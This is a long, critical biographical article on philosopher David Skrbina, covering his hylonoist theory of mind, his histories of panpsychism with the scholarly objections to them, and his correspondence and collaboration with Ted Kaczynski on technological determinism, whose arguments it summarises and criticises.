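# David Skrbina: his career and work, from panpsychism to the philosophy of technology

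## How did David Skrbina come to philosophy, and what did his doctoral thesis argue?

David Skrbina is an American philosopher of mind and technology. He earned his doctorate at the University of Bath in England in 2001 and taught at the University of Michigan–Dearborn from 2003. Philosophers of mind read him mainly for his history of panpsychism, the view that everything, living or not, has a mind or some mind-like quality. Segall (2020), for example, cites it in presenting the ancient Greek thinker Heraclitus as a panpsychist. Other readers know him for his work on technology. He corresponded with Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, wrote the introduction to Kaczynski's collected writings, and later argued in his own book that technology is a cosmic process beyond human control.

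Skrbina told the interviewer Richard Marshall that most panpsychists attribute mind to single objects, from subatomic particles to stars, but disagree about collections such as a solar system. Skrbina attributes mind to both. He also treats panpsychism as a claim about which things have minds, not about what a mind is, so almost any theory of mind can take a panpsychist form.

His work on technology centers on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people shape it. A determinist would say that once cars and paved roads exist, towns spread out and jobs move away from homes, whatever the residents would have chosen. The usual opposing view is that tools are neutral and their effects depend entirely on how people use them.

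Skrbina's main books are *Panpsychism in the West* (2005, second edition 2017) and *The Metaphysics of Technology* (2015). He also edited the essay collection *Mind That Abides* (2009) and wrote the introduction to Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2010).

### From applied mathematics to Bath

Skrbina did not set out to become a professional philosopher. He told Marshall that he went to college to study mathematics, science, computers and physics, and he earned a master's degree in applied mathematics from the University of Michigan. As an undergraduate he read Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a novel about technology and the meaning of quality. He also read Theodore Roszak and Ivan Illich, two critics of industrial society who impressed him deeply.

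The decisive influence on Skrbina was Henryk Skolimowski (1930–2018), a Polish philosopher with an Oxford doctorate who taught at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor from 1971 to 1993. Skolimowski began in logic and the philosophy of language but later turned to what he called eco-philosophy. He saw the world as a sanctuary and thought philosophers should serve life instead of standing back from it. Skrbina became his friend and collaborator, and credits him with new ways of thinking about ecology, technology and the mind. Skrbina also came to Bath through Skolimowski's contacts. By the time he finished there, he had read the Unabomber manifesto, in 1995, and had been presenting his own theory of mind for eight years.

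He was a senior lecturer in philosophy at Dearborn, according to an author's note, Porchlight Books' *David Skrbina*. Another bookseller's note, Alibris' *David Skrbina*, lists fifteen years of teaching there, which would take him to about 2018. The year he stopped and the list of courses he taught are uncertain.

### The mechanistic and the participatory worldview

*Participation, organization and mind* (Skrbina, 2001) opens with a criticism of the mechanistic worldview, which Skrbina argues Western science and philosophy inherited from Descartes and Newton and have worked within for some four centuries. A mechanist explains a whole by taking it apart, keeps the observer separate from the thing observed, prefers quantities to qualities, leaves values out of the inquiry and regards matter as inert. Mind then looks like an anomaly, confined to human beings and perhaps a few other animals.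 Skrbina believes that this worldview was once useful but now contributes to environmental damage and social distress. His alternative, the participatory worldview, starts from wholes and from interaction. It holds that the knower and the known change each other, that values form part of any adequate account of the world, and that matter is active and has mind throughout.

Skrbina combines three dictionary meanings of "participation" (to join in, to receive a share, and to have something of another thing's nature) into the idea of an exchange that always goes both ways. An animal, for example, breathes in oxygen and gives back carbon dioxide, while a plant does the reverse. Soil and air also participate under this definition.

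Skrbina drew on the physicist John Archibald Wheeler and on Skolimowski. Wheeler told a conference in Trieste in 1972 that physicists should replace the word "observer" with "participator", because nobody can measure an electron without disturbing it. Skolimowski had argued in 1967 that knowledge forms the mind while the mind extends knowledge. By 1983 he had replaced "knowledge" with "reality", so that mind and reality shape each other. Skrbina observes that both men kept human beings at the centre. Wheeler never asked whether a plant could be a participator, and Skolimowski did not explain how the brain differs from other matter in its power to take part in making reality. Panpsychism closes this gap by holding that other matter has this power too.

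Skrbina concedes that one can hold a participatory worldview without being a panpsychist, and Wheeler's physics gives little reason to become one. Most physicists count an interaction with a suitable instrument as a measurement whether or not anybody is conscious of the result, so the physics supports Skrbina's claim about exchange but not his claim about mind. He also finds participatory ideas in many panpsychists from the Greeks onward and takes the overlap as a sign of some deep connection. But he looks mainly at panpsychists, so he cannot show that such ideas are any rarer among everyone else. The positive case for the connection therefore rests on his own theory.

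### Hylonoism, step by step

Skrbina calls that theory hylonoism, from the Greek words for matter and mind. He argues that every dynamic physical system has a unified mind, which corresponds to the single point that describes the system's state. The mathematics comes from chaos theory.

To describe a pendulum's motion, a physicist needs two numbers at each moment, the angle of the arm and the velocity of the bob. On a graph with angle along one axis and velocity along the other, called a phase space, the pendulum's present state is a single point. As the pendulum swings, the point moves around a closed loop if there is no friction, or spirals inward and comes to rest at the centre if there is. If someone drives the pendulum so hard that it goes over the top, the lower half of the loop vanishes because the bob no longer swings back. The graph omits the colour of the arm and the material of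 the bob because they don't affect the motion.

More complicated systems need more axes. A body moving freely in space needs six, three for position and three for momentum, so Skrbina uses a space of 54 dimensions for the nine planets then recognised. The state of the whole system at one instant is still a single point, however many axes there are.

A brain works the same way in principle. In an example that isn't Skrbina's, if a brain had just two neurons, one firing 10 times a second and the other 40, its state would be the point (10, 40). If the rates changed to 12 and 35, the point would move to (12, 35). A third neuron would add a third axis, but the state would still be one point. Skrbina uses voltages at the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, rather than firing rates. He estimates about 100 billion neurons with a thousand synapses each, so the brain's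 state is a single point moving through a space of 100 trillion dimensions.

A person sees, hears and aches all at once, and these experiences belong to one subject. Materialists have trouble explaining how billions of separate cells produce this unity. Skrbina identifies the unity of mind with the point. The philosopher Paul Churchland had already mapped the brain in this way, arguing in 1986 that it represents features of the world by positions in such spaces, so that the smell of a rose might be a particular set of coordinates. Churchland drew a materialist conclusion from this, but Skrbina drew the opposite one. He claims as his own contribution both the identification of the point with the unity of mind and the panpsychism that follows from it. He first presented these ideas in August 1993, at a futures studies conference in Turku, Finland.

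Chaos theory adds a second correspondence. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows until prediction fails. Skrbina demonstrates this with a simple equation for population growth, starting from 0.7, 0.701, 0.7001 and 0.70001. After about 25 repetitions, the four series bear no relation to one another. The system's point still stays within a recognisable region, called a strange attractor. Skrbina compares this region to a personality, since we cannot predict a friend's next remark but would notice at once if the friend began behaving like somebody else. Particular feelings correspond to smaller regions, such as one for seeing red and another for pain in the left elbow. When the point lies where these two overlap, the person feels both.

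Every physical system has a phase space, with or without neurons, so Skrbina concludes that every physical system has a mind. He calls the mind's point in that space the *hylon*. In his view, livers, salt molecules and the solar system all have minds, and because larger systems contain smaller ones, minds contain other minds. The human body has a total mind in which the brain's is dominant. Minds vary in intensity, depending on how much a system's parts exchange with one another. The grains in a heap of sand press on their neighbours and have a faint collective mind, which fades almost to nothing if they are scattered across the room but never disappears entirely.

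### Can a point in a description be a mind?

A natural objection is that Skrbina has confused a representation with the thing it represents. The point (10, 40) records two facts about two cells, but recording them as one point does not unite the cells. Anybody can plot the temperature in Bath against the price of tea in Delhi and get a single moving point, even though there is no single thing that the point describes.

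Skrbina partly recognizes this danger. He notes that a billion neurons, one from each of a billion people, would also have a phase-space picture, and that the picture might mean nothing. This is one reason he chooses synapses as his axes, because neurons communicate at synapses. But the difficulty remains, since one could also take a single synapse from each of a billion people. On his own theory, a brain differs from such a collection in the density of exchange among its parts. In that case, the exchange unifies the parts, and the point in phase space only records their state.

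He also allows that many phase spaces could describe the same brain, whether in terms of synapses, nerve impulses or subatomic particles, and suggests that each gives a perspective on one underlying unity. That is reasonable as a claim about descriptions, but it weakens the claim that the mind *is* the point, since each phase space would have its own point for the same mind.

The theory also yields too many minds. If every configuration of matter has a hylon, then a brain minus one neuron has one, and so does the same brain minus a different neuron. These systems overlap almost completely and exchange energy almost equally intensely. Skrbina replies to worries about the body's many minds that the brain's mind dominates. This may explain why the brain's mind prevails over the liver's, but not which of the countless nearly identical brain-sized systems is the person.

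The philosopher David Chalmers had objected in 1996 that accounts of this kind describe structure and dynamics but do not explain why any of it feels like something. Skrbina answers that evolution made organisms ever better at telling their own states apart, and that they do this by feeling. That might explain why pain differs from the smell of fruit, but it does not explain why telling states apart should involve feeling at all, and a panpsychist can hardly say that feeling began with evolution.

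To his credit, Skrbina presents hylonoism as a conjecture, not a proof. He treats the identity of point and mind as a basic fact that admits no further explanation, much as Newton described gravity without saying why it exists. The comparison is too generous to hylonoism. Astronomers could use Newton's law to predict where a planet would be, and the prediction could have been wrong. Skrbina's nearest equivalent is a remark that hylonoism would lead one to expect complex structure in the sun, but ordinary physics leads one to expect that too, without mentioning mind. That leaves a resemblance between the oneness of experience and the oneness of a point, which Skrbina thinks is too close to be a coincidence. A sceptic can reply that the point is one because phase spaces are built that way.

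### A society with a mind of its own

The eighth and last chapter matters most for Skrbina's later work, because it applies the theory to human society and arrives at the subject of technology. He reasons that if exchange among neurons is accompanied by a mind, then exchange among people is too. In his view, any interacting group has a mind, from a family or a classroom to a nation. He finds predecessors in Plato, whose comparison of a city's soul with a man's he reads literally, and in the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who wrote of a collective consciousness with a life of its own.

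Skrbina takes the idea that all social life is exchange from Georg Simmel, another founder of sociology, and adds that whatever people exchange is some form of matter or energy. Buying bread is an exchange, and so are talking, which sends out sound, and merely being seen, since light travels from one person's skin to another's eye. In his view, a society that exchanges more has a more intense mind.

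Simmel had also pointed out that a willing trade leaves both sides better off, because the baker prefers the dollar and the customer prefers the loaf. Skrbina infers that exchange converts energy into value, which is one of the weaker inferences in the chapter. Energy is measurable, but he admits in a note that he uses "value" in a loose and subjective sense. The gain from a trade also need not depend on the energy involved, since two people can gain just as much from swapping two books of the same weight as from swapping two pianos.

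The next step, which does not depend on that conversion, draws on the French writer Georges Bataille, who had argued that living things normally receive more energy than they need to survive and must either grow or squander the surplus. Skrbina estimates that the Earth captures about 3 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, far more than life uses. Bataille expected growth to stop when people had filled the planet, but Skrbina argues that society can keep growing in complexity when its population can no longer rise. Capitalism speeds this up by putting each surplus back into production, which creates a larger surplus. To keep the cycle going, a society needs machines that extract energy from nature and others that coordinate trade over great distances.

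Skrbina therefore defines technology as the means by which a society extracts energy and keeps it moving among its members. A hammer or a telephone may serve its owner's purposes, but on this view technology as a whole serves the society, somewhat as blood vessels serve the body.

Skrbina then lists eight qualities that he attributes to all minds, and his argument depends mainly on two of them. *Potenza*, a term borrowed from the Renaissance philosopher Giordano Bruno, is the power of a mind. In a society it grows with the number of people, the energy they exchange and each person's mental power. *Philontos*, his own coinage, is the tendency of every system to keep itself in existence. A society constantly loses energy, so it must keep finding more. Skrbina believes this is why it pays stock traders, oil magnates and technologists well, since they all increase the flow of energy. Individuals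 gain from the same exchanges that strengthen the social mind, so nobody has to force them to take part.

Here the interests of the individual and society begin to diverge. In a long note, Skrbina argues that as societies advance, the social mind grows stronger and personal autonomy narrows. Durkheim had thought the opposite, that the collective consciousness would shrink and individuals would become freer. Skrbina's example is the motorway. A driver travels faster and farther than anyone on foot, but only where the road goes, whereas a walker could once set off in any direction. Similarly, wealth and technical power grow while self-determination, simplicity and care for the natural world decline. People mostly adapt their values to society's, and Skrbina traces many social conflicts to cases where they do not.

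Much of this would hold even if society had no mind. Societies that reward energy use will tend to get more of it, and a person who depends on a car has fewer choices than one who does not. An economist could accept both statements and still think of society as only people, rules and machines. To justify attributing a drive to society, Skrbina points out that even inert matter resists force and holds together under stress. But if a stone's resistance counts as striving to exist, then "striving" means too little to explain why oil magnates are rich. The argument from stones does not show that society strives in a fuller sense, closer to the way an animal does.

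The chapter is not fatalistic. Skrbina holds that every individual act affects the whole of society, because chaotic systems magnify small differences. He proposes a rule modelled on Kant, that we should act as though what we do will have the largest possible effect. His own account of chaos makes this less encouraging than he intends. Earlier in the thesis, he argues that each system has an energy threshold, and that a disturbance below it changes the system's path but not its overall pattern. Most of what one person does in a large society presumably falls below that threshold. Even when an act does have great consequences, the same mathematics means that no one can predict them.

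## What do his books on panpsychism argue?

Skrbina's thesis drew on panpsychists from the Greeks onward, and he later devoted *Panpsychism in the West* to them. He wanted to show that panpsychism has been common among Western philosophers. He also wanted philosophers today to seriously consider it as an answer to how mind fits into the physical world.

His history begins with Thales, who held that a magnet has a soul because it moves iron. In *Panpsychism in history*, Skrbina infers from this, and from Thales' reported opinion that all things are full of gods, that Thales believed souls were everywhere. In *Panpsychism in the West, revised edition*, he says that nearly all the major early Greek philosophers took some form of panpsychism for granted. The view declined for centuries under Christian theology, revived among sixteenth-century philosophers of nature and had its greatest following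 around 1900. Then analytic philosophers, who distrusted metaphysics, pushed it aside.

If Skrbina has read the philosophers correctly, his long list of famous panpsychists can establish that the view deserves a fair hearing, but not that it is true. In *Contemporary Panpsychism*, Turausky quotes the philosopher Peter Simons, who thought the example of Leibniz or Whitehead a poor recommendation because "everyone makes mistakes". Another philosopher, Pierfrancesco Basile, replied that panpsychists do not argue from authority, but that a theory with such supporters deserves a fair hearing.

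### Plato, Spinoza and Nietzsche

In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Panpsychism*, Skrbina uses four late dialogues to argue that Plato was a panpsychist. In the *Sophist*, a speaker refuses to believe that perfect being could lack life, soul and mind, and Skrbina adds that everything real shares in being. In the *Philebus*, Plato reasons that the human body consists of fire, air, water and earth and has a soul, so the universe, which consists of the same elements, should have one too. Skrbina extends this to everything in the universe. In the *Timaeus*, Plato gives souls to stars and plants and calls the Earth a god. In the *Laws*, he asks whether anyone can still deny that everything is full of gods.

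A reviewer of *Panpsychism in the West* (2005) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this case weak. It depends on Plato believing that anything made of the four elements has a soul. The reviewer thinks Plato more likely distinguished things with real unity from mere collections, such as a herd, and gave souls only to things with real unity. Skrbina's other arguments about Plato depend on the one from the elements, so this objection affects them as well. The passage from the *Laws* also gives little support, because Plato is discussing the stars, the moon and the seasons, and he leaves open whether souls move them from within or by some other means. Skrbina himself says that, for panpsychists, a thing's mind belongs to the thing and does not come from outside.

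He is also inconsistent about Aristotle. He told Marshall that Aristotle was clearly a panpsychist, but concedes in the encyclopedia that Aristotle technically was not one, because he thought only living things have souls.

Spinoza is a much better case. He held that only one substance exists, which he called God or Nature, and that thought and extension (taking up space) are two of its attributes. Every object is therefore both a body and an idea, and a person's mind is the idea of their body. Spinoza adds that this is as true of other individuals as it is of people, and that all are animate in different degrees. Skrbina acknowledges that scholars dispute the details, but believes most now accept that Spinoza was committed to some form of panpsychism. It is less clear that a stone's "idea" would involve any feeling.

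Skrbina reads Nietzsche's will to power as a theory of everything that exists, though readers usually treat it as a theory of human drives. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche applied it only to living things, but a year later he noted that it must be present in inorganic matter too. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he claimed the right to define all force as will to power, but only if our whole instinctual life could be explained as a development of it, an explanation he called his own theory. In his notebooks, he dismissed attraction without intention as a fiction. Many of his unconditional statements of the view come from these notebooks, which he never published himself.

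### What counts as a mind?

The reviewer also complains, more generally, that Skrbina never defines "mind". He leaves the word open deliberately, which is why he calls panpsychism a metatheory, a theory about theories of mind. Someone who believes that God creates souls could hold that God gave one to everything. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, could count a stone's resistance to pressure as its mental life. In Skrbina's view, a theory of mind can take a panpsychist form unless it explicitly limits mind to certain beings or denies that minds exist. He thinks we should extend any other theory to all things until somebody shows that we should not.

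This openness makes it easier to find panpsychists in history. Lucretius thought that the mind consisted of soft round atoms, and others on Skrbina's list thought of it in terms of behaviour. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that these thinkers may share little more than the word "mind" with a philosopher who uses it to mean consciousness.

It is also a problem for Skrbina's main argument, that mind could not have come from matter without mind. Things often do what their parts cannot. A clock tells the time although none of its gears does, and nobody finds this mysterious. If mind were only a matter of what a thing does, its appearance in evolution need not be mysterious either. Skrbina therefore needs "mind" to mean experience, and he cannot count philosophers who meant something less by it as supporters of this argument.

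In his history of panpsychism, he uses the term in what he calls a soft sense, to mean that mind is nearly universal and extends well into the inorganic world. His own version is stronger and attributes mind to every object and every collection of objects. Roelofs and Buchanan call a theory "universalist" if every whole made of conscious parts is conscious, and "restrictive" if only some are. Leibniz's view was restrictive, because he thought a heap of stones has no mind of its own even though its smallest parts do.

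Basile (2010), in *It Must be True*, also prefers a restrictive theory. He criticises a 2009 essay in which Skrbina wrote that rocks experience the world and that empiricism supports panpsychism. Basile answers that nothing we observe suggests that tables or galaxies have experiences, and that stones, unlike animals, do not move or react spontaneously. He suggests that a panpsychist could attribute experience to the smallest constituents of matter and to certain arrangements of them, such as animals, but not to rocks. Assuming that a whole has experience because its parts do would be a fallacy, like assuming that a wall is small because its bricks are.

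Basile admits that nobody has worked out in detail which arrangements would qualify. Skrbina avoids that task by including them all, but he must then accept an enormous number of overlapping minds, which was already a problem for his thesis.

### When did minds begin?

Skrbina argues that everyone must be either a panpsychist or an emergentist, someone who believes that mind arose from matter that had none. He thinks emergentists are committed to brute emergence, the appearance of mind from matter with no mental quality at all, which he considers a miracle. His argument from non-emergence takes three forms.

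His first argument concerns evolution. If mind arose at some point in the past, perhaps 100 million years ago, then two animals with no mental life must have had the first offspring that experienced anything, which Skrbina finds absurd.

He then asks which species have minds today. He argues that "the higher animals" is too vague an answer unless someone can name a physiological fact that separates them from the lower ones. The philosopher Michael Tye is at least specific, counting fish and honey bees as the simplest creatures with experience. Skrbina leaves open whether Tye's reasons are good.

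The last form concerns the fetus. An emergentist believes that a fertilised egg has no mind but a newborn baby has one, so Skrbina asks when the mind appears. He told Marshall that it could hardly happen at, say, 85,421 cells. Since any such answer seems arbitrary, he concludes that mind was there from the start and only grew. On his view, it was present in the egg and the sperm, and it is present in every cell of the body and in the parts of each cell.

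But a boundary can exist even if it is vague. No single hair makes the difference between a bald man and a man with a full head of hair, yet some men are bald. Skrbina himself mentions a closer example, that viruses and prions blur the line between living and nonliving matter. Most people would conclude that life has no sharp boundary, but few would conclude that atoms are alive. The image of the light has the same weakness, since a lamp on a dimmer can start completely dark and brighten without any sudden jump.

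A panpsychist could answer that experience is different from baldness. A man can be halfway to bald, but it is hard to imagine a creature halfway between feeling and not feeling, since even the faintest feeling is a feeling. This is a reasonable reply, but it shows at most that experience began sharply, not that it had no beginning. The idea that experience began at a particular number of cells may sound ridiculous only because we have no theory that picks one out.

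Panpsychists also face a version of the question about the fetus. Even if every cell has a mind, they need to explain when the baby's single mind, the one that sees and hears, began. On Skrbina's strong version, the developing body always has some collective mind, but this leaves open when it becomes the mind of a person.

The three puzzles therefore depend on a further premise, that experience could not arise, slowly or suddenly, from matter that lacked it. Skrbina defends this premise by contrasting mind with features that clearly evolved, such as five fingers or warm blood. He argues that those features are rearrangements of existing matter, while mind is as basic as space and time, and nobody can imagine space and time arising in a world without them.

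### Strawson and *Mind That Abides*

The most detailed defence of this premise that Skrbina knows of is "Realistic Monism", a 2006 essay by the British philosopher Galen Strawson. Strawson starts from physicalism, the view that everything real is physical. Experience is certainly real, so a physicalist must accept that it is physical. Most physicalists also believe that matter in itself has no experience at all. To hold both beliefs, they must say that experience emerges when matter becomes complex enough.

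They often compare it with the liquidity of water, which no single molecule has. Strawson rejects the comparison, as Turausky explains. Liquidity depends entirely on molecular properties such as shape, mass and charge, so someone who understood these well enough would see why water is liquid. Strawson thinks no such facts could make it equally plain why there is experience. If experience emerged anyway, nothing about the matter it emerged from would explain it. He concludes that physical things must have had some form of experience from the beginning.

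Emergentists can object that Strawson has only shown the limits of what we can understand. Skrbina argues similarly when critics complain that no test could detect a mind in an atom, replying that a gap in our knowledge does not imply a gap in nature. An emergentist can say the same about our not knowing how brains produce experience. Basile answers for the panpsychist that the experiential and the non-experiential seem to be utterly different categories, so waiting for scientists to explain the transition misses the point. That makes brute emergence hard to believe, but an emergentist can still doubt that our categories determine what nature can do. *The moral parody argument against panpsychism* warns that the reasoning in an important argument for panpsychism would equally support "panmoralism", a parallel view in ethics.

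Skrbina reprinted Strawson's essay in full in *Mind That Abides*. As editor, he wanted the contributors to assume that panpsychism is viable and work out what mind would then be like, rather than merely defend it against the charge of absurdity. Nixon (2009), in *Skrbina's Mind that Abides*, counts 17 authors and calls the book important. The contributors include Basile, who wrote about Strawson's relation to Whitehead, and the philosopher Graham Harman, who called Skrbina a "ruthless Minority Whip" in panpsychist studies.

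Skrbina's opening chapter condenses his history and adds traditions from outside the West. The Japanese Buddhist Ryogen, for example, saw a plant's sprouting, growth and death as stages on a path to enlightenment, and therefore classed plants as sentient beings. In another chapter, Skrbina develops a dual-aspect ontology, in which mind and matter are two aspects of the same reality. The American philosopher Charles Peirce held that a thing appears as matter from the outside and as consciousness from the inside, so there is no need to ask how one substance produces the other.

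According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, panpsychism is attractive because it promises a satisfying account of the human mind within a unified picture of nature. Even so, Skrbina told Marshall that only a small minority of philosophers hold the view, though it is growing.

### The other arguments and the combination problem

Skrbina examines twelve arguments for panpsychism and considers five the strongest, including the argument from non-emergence. The argument from continuity is that people are made of the same basic matter as other things, share basic structure with them, and evolved from simpler things, so other things should also have mind to some degree. A critic can accept the common origin and still doubt that the shared features are the ones that matter for mind. Skrbina uses "dynamic sensitivity" to mean the reasoning from chaos theory behind hylonoism.

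The argument from "theoretical primacy" comes from Strawson. Nobody has evidence that any matter lacks experience, so Skrbina thinks we should assume panpsychism until someone disproves it, and he doubts anyone could. However, nobody has observed experience in a stone either, and being impossible to disprove is not a reason to accept a theory.

The remaining argument, "last man standing", is that materialists have failed to explain the mind, so materialism is probably false, and panpsychism is the main alternative. This works only if panpsychism's other rivals also fail and panpsychism has no equally serious problem. Dualists and idealists would deny that their views fail. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Nagel derived panpsychism from four premises that he found more plausible than their denials, but he still placed it among the "hopelessly unacceptable solutions" to the mind-body problem.

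The most serious problem for panpsychism is the combination problem, the question of how small minds could combine into a larger one. A reviewer of *The Mental as Fundamental* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks us to imagine four subjects. One has only your present sights, another only your sounds, a third only your smells, and a fourth only your feelings of touch. We can perhaps imagine a fifth subject who has all these experiences together, but the four original points of view have not merged into it. Either they still exist separately, or some of them have disappeared.

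Skrbina describes the combination problem as "a call for details" and expects field theory and the study of dynamical systems to help. He notes that it affects only panpsychists who build larger minds out of smaller ones. He also argues that explaining how minds combine is easier than explaining how mind arose from mindless matter. This is his best reply, because a panpsychist at least starts with some experience. But it may be just as hard to explain how a new subject appears, whether or not its parts were already subjects.

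In *The Last Man Standing Argument for Panpsychism*, Basile (2011) gives reasons to doubt that panpsychism survives the elimination. One could avoid the combination problem by supposing that matter contains simple qualities, such as colours, that are not yet anybody's experience. The reviewer reports that Basile rejects this idea, insisting that an experience cannot exist without someone who has it. The smallest parts of matter must then be tiny subjects, and the panpsychist has to explain how they form one person. If a new subject appears when they come together, the panpsychist has accepted something very like the emergence that was supposed to rule out materialism. The reviewer agrees that experiences need subjects, but thinks the simple qualities could be less than experiences. That would avoid Basile's objection by giving up the claim that minds are everywhere.

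In his chapter of the same 2011 volume, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Skrbina answers the combination problem by arguing that small minds must combine somehow, because we have unified minds. The reviewer finds this more forceful than convincing. A materialist could argue in the same way that brains must produce consciousness somehow, because conscious people exist, and Skrbina does not accept that answer.

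## How did he come to work with Ted Kaczynski, and what did he take from him?

Ted Kaczynski (1942–2023) entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan and taught at Berkeley for two years before moving to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995, his bombs killed three people and injured 23. In his manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", he argued that industrial technology destroys human freedom and dignity and called for a revolution to end it.

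Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, describes how the manifesto reached the public. In 1995 Kaczynski sent it to The New York Times and The Washington Post and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. The FBI recommended printing it, hoping to identify the author. The Post printed it on 19 September. Members of Kaczynski's family recognised his way of arguing, and the FBI arrested him the following April.

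Skrbina read the manifesto in the Post on the day it came out. Jeffrey Young describes what followed in *The Unabomber's Pen Pal* (2012), a profile for The Chronicle of Higher Education. According to the extract in Afflictor's *Today, Skrbina Is Something Like A Friend To Kaczynski*, Skrbina admired the clarity of the argument and its use of major scholars, but had doubts. In November 2003 he wrote to Kaczynski in prison, asking why people should destroy the system rather than reform it, and how Kaczynski thought they ought to live.

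By 2012 the two had exchanged more than 150 letters. Young called Skrbina "something like a friend" to Kaczynski, and an intellectual sparring partner who sent Kaczynski's writings to a private e-mail list and sometimes advocated his message. Skrbina also taught Kaczynski's ideas to his students. His biography for SXSW's *What Can We Learn from the Unabomber?* (2013) lists *Confronting Technology*, a college text he edited in 2009.

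### Who wrote *Technological Slavery*?

Kaczynski wrote *Technological Slavery*, though people sometimes describe it as a joint work. Skrbina helped compile it, received the letters that fill nearly a hundred of its pages, and contributed one essay. In *On the Question of Technological Slavery* (Skrbina, 2015), he recalls that he and Kaczynski began looking for an American publisher in 2006 and found none in two years. A small Swiss firm, Xenia, then published Kaczynski's *The Road to Revolution* (2008), with Skrbina's "A Revolutionary for Our Times" as an afterword.

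The English printing had only 400 copies. Two years later the American publisher Feral House issued a revised edition, Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2010), and moved Skrbina's essay to the front as the introduction. Kaczynski disliked the new title but agreed to it because he wanted a corrected text in print. Skrbina says that neither he nor Kaczynski made money from the book.

The fourth edition of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2022) omits Skrbina's essay but keeps the letters to him. Kaczynski calls these letters the most important part of the book after the manifesto, and six of the eight appendices relate to them. He also thanks Skrbina for raising arguments that made him write down ideas he had been "incubating for years".

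### The letters on reform

The book prints nine letters to Skrbina, dated from January 2004 to July 2005. The two men disagree mainly about reform. Kaczynski argues that "objective" factors, his term for material conditions such as the available technology, shape a society in the long run, and that human choices mostly do not. He concludes that reformers who leave the technology in place are wasting their effort. He also argues that nobody can plan a society's development, because nobody can predict it.

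In his foreword, Kaczynski accepts that a person or group can decide what to do with a particular device at a particular time, but he denies that anyone controls the overall development of technology or its long-term effects. One of his examples in the manifesto is the car. A person may decline to buy one but cannot control how a city grows around other people's cars.

Moen explains that Kaczynski adds an argument from competition in his later book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). A country that gives up fossil fuels leaves more for its rivals, who grow stronger by burning them. Restraint therefore weakens those who practise it, and the least restrained come to dominate.

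Even if material conditions steer societies, Kaczynski argues, revolutionaries can change a society's course by attacking those conditions. He sees this as easier than reform because revolutionaries only have to break a complicated system once, rather than guide it towards a chosen result for decades. He also accepts that individual decisions can occasionally change history, and defends this claim in an appendix to the later editions.

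Kaczynski expects the survivors to live freer lives in small communities, and he expects the change to be irreversible. If no one can predict how a society will develop, he cannot know either of these things, even though destroying a society takes less foresight than steering it. The same competition that favors burning fuel would also favor the first community to rebuild an engine, so the change might be reversed.

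### The argument of the introduction

In *A Revolutionary for Our Times* (Skrbina, 2010), Skrbina asks readers to separate Kaczynski's crimes from his ideas, since an argument is no weaker because the person making it is in prison. He complains that during the Unabomber case almost everyone attacked Kaczynski's character and hardly anyone discussed what he had written. Some critics said that discussing a murderer's ideas would dignify him. Skrbina concedes that it may, but thinks the subject is too important to ignore. He adds that prisoners keep their right to speak.

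A prisoner's right to speak does not oblige anyone to publish or debate what he writes. Moen raises the more serious worry that discussing ideas spread by violence may help make violence an effective way to spread them. He discusses Kaczynski's views anyway, because they are already widely known and he would rather see them criticised than left alone.

Skrbina also addressed the suspicion that Kaczynski was insane. In a footnote to the 2008 version, he says that he is no psychologist but that he found Kaczynski stable, rational and lucid in a couple of hundred pages of letters. A government-appointed psychologist had diagnosed Kaczynski with paranoid schizophrenia. Skrbina reports that two prison psychologists called this diagnosis ridiculous, but his only source for this was Kaczynski. Lucid letters are weak evidence about a diagnosis, but Skrbina's case requires only that Kaczynski could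 argue, and the letters are good evidence of that.

His own argument begins with evolution. By his count, humans have existed for about two million years and have farmed or lived in villages and cities for only the last 10,000, or 0.5 per cent of that time. If the species were a man of 50, this period would be his last three months. Skrbina imagines taking a 50-year-old hunter-gatherer to a farm for the first month, a village for the second and a series of cities for the third. On the last day the man sees jet aircraft, computers and nuclear weapons. His hosts then give him a suit and a house in the suburbs and wish him a good life. Skrbina thinks humanity is no better off than this man.

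The story makes a long history easy to picture, but makes adaptation look harder than it is. The man has to learn everything at 50, whereas over 10,000 years roughly 400 generations each grew up with the tools of their time. Skrbina anticipates this objection and replies that our bodies and minds are still those of hunter-gatherers. That may explain why people overeat when sugar and fat are cheap, but it does not show that they cannot live well in cities. Course notes on the essay, *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery*, add that natural conditions may have favoured reproduction without making anybody happy.

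Skrbina then lists the damage. Cars kill about 1.3 million people a year, 26 per cent of Americans count as mentally ill, and species are disappearing at an unprecedented rate. An American government study of 16 educational technology products, covering more than 9,400 students in 132 schools, found no improvement in test scores. He also cites a survey in which 51 per cent of North Americans were "technological pessimists", and infers a widespread feeling that something is wrong. But that category includes people who are merely indifferent to technology, so the survey cannot support his inference.

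The list is also one-sided. Skrbina says that depression and dementia were rarely seen in ancient times, but nobody diagnosed them in the Stone Age, and dementia mostly affects people who live to be old. He says little about what technology prevents. Moen makes the same complaint about Kaczynski, noting that average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks to things like vaccines, sewers and clean water.

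Moen suspects that Kaczynski leaves out these benefits because of an unstated ethical view. Kaczynski wrote that a "primitive man" can accept the risk of disease stoically because it is nobody's fault, whereas modern dangers are imposed on people. Moen asks why people today could not be stoical too. A child who dies of an infection loses as much as one who dies in a car crash, whoever is to blame. Skrbina is more candid, calling primitive life hard and sometimes cruel, but he does not weigh that hardship against the modern harms he lists.

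He summarises Kaczynski's case in five steps:

1. Human beings evolved with simple technology, which is their natural state.
2. Modern society is radically different and puts unprecedented stress on people and nature.
3. The stress will get much worse, until the system completely manipulates people to serve its own needs.
4. Nobody can reform the system to prevent this.
5. The system must therefore be brought to an end.

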